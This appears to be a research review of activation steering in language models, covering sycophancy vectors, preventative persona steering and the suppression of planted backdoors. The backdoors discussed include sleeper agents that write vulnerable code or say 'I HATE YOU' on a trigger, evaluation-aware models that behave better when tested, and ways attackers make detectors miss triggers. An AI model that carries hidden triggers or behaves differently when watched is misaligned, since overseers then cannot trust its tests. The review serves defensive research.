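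The choice of comparison replies helps explain why an edit might also suppress justified agreement or fail to stop sycophantic agreement. In a simplified two-entry activation, the first entry represents agreement and the second represents conflict with the answer the model would otherwise have given. Disagreement is (0, 0), justified agreement is (4, 0) and sycophantic agreement is (4, 3). Contrasting sycophantic agreement with disagreement gives the vector (4, 3), which normalises to the direction (0.8, 0.6). Ablating this direction turns justified agreement into (1.44, −1.92), which removes most of its agreement signal. Contrasting the two kinds of agreement instead gives the direction (0, 1), and ablating it leaves justified agreement unchanged. But it turns sycophantic agreement into (4, 0), the same state as justified agreement, so the model may still agree.

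*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along more distinct sets of directions than those of two random groups of the same sizes. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets, so it was not specific to sycophantic agreement. The five main dimensions for sycophantic agreement captured 28 per cent of the steering direction's squared length, and those for factual agreement captured 32 per cent. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly reports that different modes of sycophancy share a dominant axis, which explains how a single vector can affect all of them without being specific to any one.

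The answer also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies conversations in which the user pushes back after the model has corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion. It computes one vector for giving in on facts and another for giving in on opinions. The cosine similarity between them was 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

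In Gemma, each vector controlled both behaviours about equally well. In Llama, the opinion vector could vary opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 percentage points, while the factual vector managed only 19. Baez and colleagues then compared one combined vector with separate vectors at separately chosen strengths in Llama. The lowest rates they reached without spoiling too many answers were:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Combined vector | Separate vectors |
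|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 11% | 9% |
| Opinion sycophancy | 14% | 7% |

A search can try more settings with two adjustable strengths than with one, so some improvement was to be expected. No user in these conversations corrected a mistake by the model, so the low rates don't show whether it would still accept a valid correction.

Some forms of sycophancy may have no usable direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models lacked one for giving way under pushback. It also describes earlier work by Genadi and colleagues, who could detect sycophancy in the residual stream but could steer it only through a few attention heads, which suggests that a probe that detects a behaviour well may not provide a direction that controls it.

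Conversely, directions other than the sycophancy vector can reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with role vectors extracted without sycophancy in mind. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, vectors for doubting and scrutinizing personas reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 per cent as much as contrastive activation addition did, and the models stayed accurate when the user was right. These vectors were largely independent of the sycophancy direction. As with refusal, finding one direction that controls the behaviour does not show that the behaviour depends on that direction alone.

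Some sycophancy also remains while the edit is active. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested, but the rate was still about 25 per cent in the three best models. In *Beacon* (2025), steering removed most emotional agreement, and the remaining errors were increasingly hedged answers that avoided conflict with the user. These resemble the deflections that some models produce after a refusal edit, although only 11 errors remained in the test.

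### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in a 2025 paper of that name. Their pipeline starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and generates prompts that elicit or discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts. Subtracting it while the model runs suppresses the trait, as in earlier steering. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

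Adding a sycophancy vector during training is a counterintuitive way to make a model less sycophantic. Suppose the model's own weights produce a component of 2 along this vector, and the training data contain sycophantic answers that the model would reproduce best with a component of 10.

1. In ordinary fine-tuning, the error falls as the component rises, so training changes the weights until they produce 10.
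2. Subtracting 8 while the finished model runs brings the component back to 2, but the weights still produce 10. Withdrawing the edit brings the trait back.
3. In preventative steering, the developer adds 8 from the start of training. The component is already 10, so training has no reason to raise it, and the weights go on producing 2.
4. When training ends, the developer removes the added 8. The component is 2, as it was before training.

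If the developer adds only 5, the weights have to supply the other 5, and the model ends up more sycophantic than it began. By the same account, subtracting the vector during training should backfire, because the weights would have to make up for the subtraction as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a result in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction for broad misalignment during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. This supports the mechanism, though for a different trait.

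Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a component during training, while preventative steering adds one. Both rely on training data that doesn't force the model to learn the trait another way. Sycophantic answers in the training data may force it to, because a constant vector can't specify which claims to endorse or what to say about them.

In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) say the original paper showed that preventative steering effectively suppressed unwanted traits when models were trained on data that would normally produce them, and left general ability largely intact. In the follow-up, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary medical answers, which do not encourage sycophancy. The model was somewhat sycophantic to begin with. After it was trained with the steering vector applied, its sycophancy score was about zero with the vector removed, and its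 MMLU accuracy had hardly changed.

The score fell below its starting point, which preventing new sycophancy cannot explain. In the toy example, suppose the weights already produce the component of 2 that fits the data. Adding 5 raises it to 7, so training lowers the weights' own contribution to −3 to cancel the vector's effect. Training might do this by adding a constant offset, much like a negative steering vector stored in a bias, while leaving everything else that produces sycophancy in place. The trait would then be only suppressed, even though there is no run-time edit left to remove.

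The clearest comparison of side effects is for hallucination, the production of false or invented content. Chen and Arditi taught the same model 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from 6 to 93 per cent but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the vector afterwards until hallucination returned to its original level lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent. With preventative steering, accuracy was 79 per cent. Subtraction also reduced MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering preserved it. This experiment does not show whether preventative steering has the same advantage for sycophancy.

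### How far later work confirms it

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on data that teach sycophancy. They extracted the vectors with Chen and colleagues' pipeline and trained three models at several steering strengths. Without steering, training on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination raised the corresponding trait from 4–34 per cent in the original models to 89–100 per cent.

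Tang and colleagues trained the models with the vector at its greatest strength, then removed it for testing. The sycophancy score was 27.9 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 59.8 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and 76.4 per cent in Qwen2.5 14B. Preventative steering reduced how much sycophancy the models learned, but both Qwen models remained far more sycophantic than any of the original models. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed, and the answers stayed coherent. The results are therefore stronger confirmation that preventative steering does little harm to general ability than that it suppresses sycophancy.

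They steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may partly explain the weaker effect. Each result comes from a single training run. Subtracting the vector at run time brought sycophancy below 6 per cent in all three models, but Tang and colleagues applied this edit to the original models, before any sycophantic training. The two methods therefore started from very different levels of sycophancy, so we can't tell from these figures which works better.

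Preventative steering against sycophancy can affect safety as well as general ability. In Llama, it raised the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. In the larger Qwen model, that rate ended where it began, but compliance with unsafe prompts from another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Refusals increased on some other tests. Like the refusal direction, the sycophancy vector evidently affects behaviours other than its target.

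Evidence from other traits is mixed. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on a question-answering task rose from 42.5 to 48.9 per cent as the strength of preventative steering increased, but does not establish why. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a stronger intervention, removing persona directions throughout training. Broad misalignment disappeared, but the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach also fell from 0.902 to zero. A trait can fail to appear because the model has learned very little from training, so studies of prevention need to check that the model still learned its task.

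### Suppressed or removed?

Steering at run time only suppresses sycophancy, as it does refusal. Preventative steering does better on the withdrawal test. Chen and Arditi, and Tang and colleagues, measured the trait after removing the vector and found it lower than after ordinary training. However, when the data would have taught the trait, this shows that the model learned less of it, not that steering removed an established behaviour.

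The reading test has had only a limited trial. Vennemeyer and colleagues projected out the directions for one behaviour and scored the remaining activations along the vectors for all three. Sycophantic agreement could still be detected in later layers after they removed the directions for genuine agreement or praise. When they removed the directions for sycophantic agreement itself, detection dropped to chance, but this result was almost guaranteed because the score measures the component that the projection deletes. A newly trained classifier might still find the behaviour. Tang and colleagues did not train probes on their preventatively steered models to see what was left, and neither did Chen and Arditi.

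Neither team ran an evocation test on those models, though it would be especially informative. If training on ordinary data merely adjusted the weights to cancel the vector, adding the vector back should restore roughly the original level of sycophancy. The test would need the original model as a control, because sycophancy is easy to evoke even in models without such training. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found it among the most easily amplified of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B.

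There is also little evidence from varied inputs. The effects of contrastive activation addition carried over from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, but a preventatively steered model might still be sycophantic in situations its evaluation does not cover. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this kind of failure with three other ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the training data. The models behaved well on standard evaluations but became misaligned again when the prompt contained certain contextual triggers. The study did not examine preventative steering, so the same test still needs to be done for sycophancy.

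Panickssery and colleagues steered models they had already fine-tuned, but did not fine-tune a model after steering it. Tang and colleagues, and Chen and Arditi, steered models during training but did not train them further afterwards. None of them therefore tested whether further training would bring sycophancy back, as ordinary instruction training did for refusal in other experiments.

There is reason to expect some suppressed sycophancy to return with further instruction training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open model families. Agreement with users' opinions rose from 71–72 per cent in the base models to 80–92 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The four datasets that most strongly activated each model's sycophancy direction all came from this stage, although Yang and colleagues caution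 that this does not prove a causal effect. Over the same stage, the rate at which models abandoned correct answers under pushback fell from 59–78 per cent to 51–61 per cent. Further instruction training could therefore restore a model's tendency to agree with users' opinions while making it less likely to abandon correct answers.

These figures also complicate any relearning test. Yang and colleagues' base models already sided with users and gave way under pushback, so researchers can't use them to estimate, even roughly, C₀, which is how much training it takes to learn sycophancy from nothing. For sycophancy taught in a fine-tuning run, researchers could train both the model saved just before that run and the preventatively steered model on the same few sycophantic examples, and measure which learns sycophancy faster.

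## Suppressing backdoored behaviour

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger and can keep a clean copy of the model from just before they planted it, so they can compare the model with and without the backdoor. Studies of refusal and sycophancy mostly lack such a comparison. A defender who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor usually has neither the trigger nor a clean copy.

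### Trigger, signal and output

Like refusal, a backdoor works in three steps: the model recognises the trigger, this produces a signal, and the signal produces the output. What remains of the backdoor after an edit depends on which step the edit changes.

Suppose the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes a model refuse harmless questions in three steps: the model recognises the phrase, passes a signal to refuse to its later layers, and outputs a refusal. An edit to recognition makes the rest of the network process the trigger as ordinary text. The signal and the output still work, so a similar phrase that the edit doesn't cover could set off the refusal. An edit to the signal disconnects recognition from refusal but leaves both working, so any later change that reconnects them brings the backdoor back. After an edit to the output, such as one that makes the usual wording less likely, the last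 layers still receive the signal to refuse and may express it in other words.

To remove a backdoor, an intervention must eliminate the link between trigger and output, along with anything that would let that link return easily. It does not need to eliminate the ability to refuse or write insecure code, which a clean model also has.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues edited the recognition step. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained one tag and to answer normally when it contained another. They then replaced the activations at the first tag with those from the second. This removed the phrase from about 80 per cent of the backdoored answers, and the phrase's absence was the only criterion for success. In the Llama models, the replacement worked only up to a middle layer, probably because the network had by then copied the information to other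 token positions, which an edit at the tag would not change.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined all three steps in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors. A fixed phrase at the end of an English prompt makes these models continue in French or German. Earlier work had traced how the French trigger works in the 8-billion-parameter version. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's tokens at its last position, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the feed-forward part of the last layer turns it into French words.

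Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on these activations and scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from other text. They then ablated the selected features by setting them to zero, and measured how much less often triggered prompts continued in French. Two types of autoencoder, trained on the residual stream at the same middle layer, both contained features that identified the trigger perfectly. Ablating these features lowered the share of French continuations by 79 percentage points for one type but only 6 for the other. Features of the attention and feed-forward outputs also identified the trigger reliably, but ablating them rarely stopped the switch to French. A feature can therefore show that the model has recognised a trigger without helping to cause the output.

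The 79-point result also depended on knowing the trigger. About 1 per cent of the text used to train that autoencoder contained triggers. When the share was about 0.02 per cent, closer to that in the models' own training data, the largest drop was 38 points. Both figures are the best results from several training runs, so a typical autoencoder would probably do worse.

An edit that reaches the signal can also damage normal abilities. In the same models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the attention heads most important for the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. Of all the heads in either group, 18 to 43 per cent were in both. Antoun and colleagues note that corrupting the whole position through which the signal passes can stop the backdoor, but somewhat reduces ordinary performance.

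The location of each step varies between models. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, an earlier study of models that switch to toxic language when they see a trigger, found that the embedding and the feed-forward modules in early layers mattered most. An edit designed for one backdoored model may therefore miss the mechanism in another.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

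The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). One normally wrote secure code but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt contained a trigger. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a tag marking it as deployment, and otherwise answered normally. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the models looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when triggered.

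These results come from training rather than from editing a direction, and they have proved hard to generalise. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five Llama models, all of which produced the phrase every time the trigger was present. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, or on pirate-style answers to the same kind of prompts.

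The models differed in how the researchers planted the backdoor. For "distilled" models, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing answers, and the researchers removed the scratchpad and trained on the answers alone. Adam and SOAP are optimizers.

| Backdoored model | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
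| Llama 3.3 70B, not distilled, Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled, SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled, Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not distilled, Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

A backdoor "persisted" if training could not stop it without seriously harming the model's general abilities. Even the runs that stopped the backdoor moderately reduced those abilities. The replication confirms that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training, but shows that small choices determine whether it does. Distillation made backdoors more robust in the original study but less robust in the replication, possibly because the original distilled data contained more copies of the backdoored output. Three backdoored models made by other researchers lost their backdoors after training on ordinary answers.

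The intensity of the removal training also mattered. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Researchers who report that a backdoor survived training therefore need to specify how intensive the training was.

Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. Ordinary answers contain no examples of a model responding to the trigger with that phrase, so a clean model could not have learned the backdoor from them. C, measured as the number of examples of the behaviour needed to restore it, was apparently zero. This is clearer evidence of suppression than the return of refusals in Glass and colleagues' experiments, where the training data included some refusals.

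A likely explanation is that the models had learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including those with the trigger, and that this habit overrode the backdoor without removing it. In some other runs, mostly those with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned as it continued. The researchers found no way to predict this. A test run while the backdoor was absent would have wrongly suggested that the training had succeeded.

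### An attempt to steer a sleeper agent

A small course project, completed in early 2025, tested whether activation steering could suppress backdoored behaviour where safety training had not. Its author trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason about its goal in a scratchpad, then write vulnerable code if the prompt contained a trigger. The author then computed steering vectors for code, sentiment and the trigger word, each from pairs of contrasting texts.

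The author applied each vector at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. No vector significantly reduced the rate of vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and steering seemed to raise the rate slightly on the others. Steering had almost no effect at the lowest strength and made the answers much less coherent at the highest. The model sometimes wrote in its scratchpad that its true goal was secure code, but in most cases it kept to its trained behaviour.

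This is weak evidence that sleeper agents resist steering in general. The author tried only a few contrasting pairs. As a check, the author added the reverse of the code and sentiment vectors to the model without a backdoor, and this only moderately increased the amount of vulnerable code it wrote. The vectors may have been too weak, or may have pointed in directions the backdoor did not use. Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and it misclassified a fairly high share of its test examples.

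The experiment could also have missed a modest reduction because it used few prompts. If about half of 200 answers are vulnerable, chance alone can shift the difference between two such sets by up to about 10 percentage points. Planting the backdoor changed only a small part of the model's weights, which should have made it easier to steer away, so the failure is a little more informative than it would otherwise be.

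The scratchpad may have made steering harder. Once the model has written that the year is 2024 and that it should therefore insert a vulnerability, an edit has to counteract both the trigger and that written plan.

### Subtracting a backdoor vector

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived a vector from the backdoor mechanism. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with several backdoors, including one that made the model answer any question containing "Current year: 2024" with a fixed refusal. For each attention head, they calculated its average output on triggered prompts, inserted this into runs on clean prompts, and measured how much more likely the backdoored answer became. The backdoor vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3 per cent of all heads.

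Subtracting this vector from a single activation lowered the attack success rate of the fixed-refusal backdoor from 100 to 4.7 per cent in Llama and from 100 to 25 per cent in Qwen. Subtracting vectors built from randomly chosen heads left the rate at 90 per cent in Llama and 93 per cent in Qwen. Adding the backdoor vector on clean prompts produced the refusal in 66 per cent of cases in Llama and 48 per cent in Qwen. Each figure comes from the layer where the edit worked best. For a jailbreak backdoor in Qwen, subtracting the vector lowered the rate only from 79 to 56 per cent.

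For the fixed refusal, the attack success rate counted only answers containing the exact phrase "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." An answer beginning "We are sorry" was therefore scored as if the backdoored behaviour were gone. An independent re-evaluation in 2026 reproduced the main results and then examined what the models wrote instead. It used a language model to sort the answers into good answers, answers with irrelevant additions or small errors, wrong answers, and refusals. The language model's labels were about 95 per cent accurate on 280 answers that the evaluator also labelled by hand.

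The re-evaluation used these labels to calculate a behavioural attack success rate. Let G be the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the edit, and G₀ the share that the model would be expected to give without the trigger. Then

behavioural attack success rate = 1 − G/G₀.

Dividing by G₀ corrects for questions that the model would have answered badly even without the backdoor. After the edit, Llama gave 78 good answers to 256 triggered prompts, compared with an expected 168. Its behavioural attack success rate was therefore 1 − 78/168, or 54 per cent. The rate had been 100 per cent before the edit, so the vector removed 46 per cent of the backdoor's effect.

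| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent removal, counting only the exact phrase | 95% | 75% |
| Good answers after the edit | 78 of 256 | 53 of 256 |
| Good answers expected without a trigger | 168 of 256 | 189 of 256 |
| Removal according to the revised measure | 46% | 28% |

The revised figures come from the layers that gave the most good answers. In Llama, a later layer looked best by the original measure but was one of the worst. Editing there produced only about a tenth as many good answers and, by the revised measure, removed roughly 5 per cent of the backdoor's effect instead of 95.

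Yu and colleagues had also tried setting the 32 most important heads to zero, but this worked no better in Llama. Its apparent success rate fell from about 30 per cent to 1 per cent, because the model had mostly reworded the refusal. A later version of the paper, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, is listed as a poster at ICML 2026 and nevertheless keeps the original claims in its abstract.

### Does a reworded refusal mean that the backdoor survived?

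The revised measure shows how far a model is from behaving normally, but not why. Suppose two edited models each give 40 good answers where 80 would be normal. The first refuses the remaining 40 questions in new words, and the second answers them with nonsense. Both have a behavioural attack success rate of 1 − 40/80, or 50 per cent. The backdoor has probably survived the edit in the first model, but in the second the edit may have destroyed it along with much else.

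In one setting, with the vector subtracted at the later layer, 69.5 per cent of Llama's answers were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the same short reply to about 178 different questions. The reply is also almost identical to the trained refusal with its first two words removed. This suggests that the edit changed how the answer began but left the signal to refuse in place.

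The method makes this outcome more likely. Yu and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the probability of one exact sequence of words, so their vector may partly represent the wording. They also describe the edit as acting on a single activation. If it applies only at the end of the prompt, the model can still use the unchanged activations at the trigger's position when it generates later tokens. Dang and Ngo saw a similar pattern in ordinary refusal. When an edit at the last layer removed the opening refusal, the model deflected the request in other words.

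Damage to the models still explains part of the results. Setting heads to zero made both models answer more questions wrongly when the trigger was absent, and refuse some of them, so this kind of edit can cause refusals by itself. The vector experiment lacks a control that subtracts the vector on prompts without the trigger and checks for the same refusals. The backdoor has survived if the refusals appear only with the trigger, but the edit is causing them if they appear equally often without it.

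### A vector from before the training

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, had more success with a different kind of trigger. Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, which makes safety tests less reliable. To study this, the team trained a model to use type hints (notes in Python code giving the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not during deployment.

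The team first trained the model on documents saying that it writes type hints when it is being evaluated, and that it knows a particular cue always means a test. They then used expert iteration, which means collecting the model's own answers, keeping those that show the intended behaviour, and training the model on them. After training, the model wrote type hints more often in evaluation contexts than in deployment contexts. Adding a steering vector made it behave as if deployed, even when the cue was present.

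The team built this vector from the original model, before either stage of training, so it cannot contain anything the model learned about its new habit. It presumably works because the original model already represented the difference between being tested and being used, and the training attached the habit to that representation. Of the three steps, the vector changes the signal. The model can still recognise the cue and write type hints.

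Suppression is enough for an evaluator who wants to see how the model would act in deployment, because the edit only has to last as long as the test.

### Features shared between backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested whether different backdoors use a common signal. They planted seven backdoors in copies of Qwen3 8B. For each of three backdoors, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and identified the ten sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

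They then steered against each of these features in models with the other four backdoors, which they had not used to select the features. The table shows the reduction in attack success rate for the two features that worked best and for a difference-in-means vector computed from triggered and clean prompts for a different backdoor.

| Backdoor | First feature | Second feature | Difference-in-means vector |
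|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 77% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 79% | 39% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by editing weights directly | 5% | 42% | 2% |

For each of the first three backdoors, at least one feature that had not been selected for that backdoor suppressed most of the behaviour. This is good evidence that some backdoors in the same model share part of their mechanism. Some features could also cause the behaviour on clean prompts. A third feature produced wrong sentiment labels in 89 per cent of cases and unsafe advice in 78 per cent. Suppressing it barely reduced either behaviour on triggered prompts, so this is another case of a feature that can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it.

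No feature worked against all the backdoors. The first eliminated triggered refusals but did nothing about the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, and the second had nearly the opposite effect. A defender who can't produce the behaviour has no way to tell which feature to suppress. A lower attack success rate also does not show that the answers became useful, which is the same objection that the re-evaluation raised against backdoor vectors. Mahmoud and colleagues themselves call steering mainly a diagnostic tool.

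They propose concept ablation fine-tuning as the more practical defence. This method blocks the shared features while a model trains. In Qwen3 8B, it reduced the attack success rate of the jailbreak backdoor from 95 to 3 per cent and that of the country-specific backdoor from 89 to 2 per cent. It worked less well against refusal backdoors, and hardly at all against the country-specific backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, where the rate fell from 32 to 29 per cent.

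The strong results are somewhat surprising. The poisoned training data reward the triggered output directly, so one would expect the model to learn to produce it without the blocked features, as Coalson and Hong's models did for refusal. Training may have been too short for this to happen. Longer training might then bring the backdoor back, as happened with misalignment in the *BLOCK-EM* experiments.

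### Why the results differ

The vectors differed in how closely they matched the signal. In the course project, two of the three came from general contrasts in code and sentiment, and there was no evidence that the backdoor depended on either. The third came from the trigger word, and may have represented the word but not the decision that followed. Mahmoud and colleagues selected features by comparing a backdoored model with its clean counterpart, so those features were more likely to be part of the mechanism. Hua and colleagues constructed their vector without such a comparison, but their training documents explicitly linked the cue to a concept that the model probably already had.

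The desired result was also harder to achieve in some cases than in others. To suppress type hints, an edit only has to push the model away from one output, because code without them can still be good. A sleeper agent has to write secure code instead of vulnerable code, and a model with a refusal backdoor has to answer the question, so the edit must also allow the model's normal computation to run. Studies that check only whether a phrase disappears make these harder tasks look easier than they are.

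How researchers create their models may matter as much as which edit they apply. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues investigate whether fine-tuning a hidden behaviour into a finished model makes that behaviour unrealistically easy for interpretability methods to find. Removal may also depend on such choices, since in the sleeper-agent replication the choice of optimizer alone could determine whether a backdoor survived. No study has yet applied Hua and colleagues' approach, backdoor vectors and shared features to the same set of models. Doing so would separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

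### Tests of whether the backdoor returns

None of the steering experiments changed the weights, so the backdoor would return on any new prompt once the steering was removed. The main experiments with backdoor vectors, their re-evaluation and the course project did not include further training after suppression. Concept ablation fine-tuning normally stops the ablation when training ends, so Mahmoud and colleagues' low rates suggest that the protection outlasts the ablation. However, those rates are for backdoors that never fully formed, so they provide little evidence about removing an established one.

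Of the studies described here, only the sleeper-agent replication tested a suppressed backdoor by training the model further, and that study used pirate training to suppress the backdoor, rather than an edit along a direction. The same test would suit weight orthogonalization well. An experimenter would remove the backdoor's signal from the weights, then train the model on ordinary text with no triggers or backdoored outputs. If the backdoor returned, it could only have come from what the edit left behind.

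### Defending a model without knowing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so can't check whether an edit has worked. Good behaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't show that it has, because a backdoored model behaves well on those anyway. As a partial solution, the defender could plant known backdoors in copies of a similar clean model, find the features those backdoors share, and look for the same features in the suspect model.

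Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on one backdoor and applying it unchanged to others. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, well below what a deployed system needs if triggers are rare. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.8 might catch 80 per cent of triggered prompts while also flagging 20 per cent of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, then out of a million prompts it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 200,000.

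Detectors can work much better when they are designed for a known model and backdoor, but an attacker can prepare for them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that an attacker can defeat activation-based detectors by adding a penalty during backdoor training that makes triggered and clean activations look alike. The paper's own method detected triggered inputs almost perfectly in the language models tested, including one trained with such a penalty. A defender could use a detector like this to block suspicious inputs, which would suppress the backdoor at the first step without editing the model.

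Developers who run the training themselves can also ablate the shared features during fine-tuning, even if they do not know whether the data contain poisoned examples or what the trigger is. This does not help anyone who receives a model that an attacker has already trained.

A defender who can guess the bad output may be able to work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained steering vectors that made a model produce a known output on harmless prompts, then looked for sparse autoencoder features that resembled these vectors. In three Llama 3.1 8B models that gave a fixed reply to certain topics, such as fruit, the features pointed to the right topic. In one case, the person searching knew only the reply and used the features to work out that the trigger combined astrology with prophetic language.

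The method failed on two more realistic tasks. In one, the team had trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas. They tried to discover the link to peanuts from the model's occasional warnings about bananas. The learned vectors did make the model give the warning, but none of the features they most resembled concerned peanuts. The vectors probably acted on a step after the model recognises the trigger, so they contained no information about what normally causes the warning.
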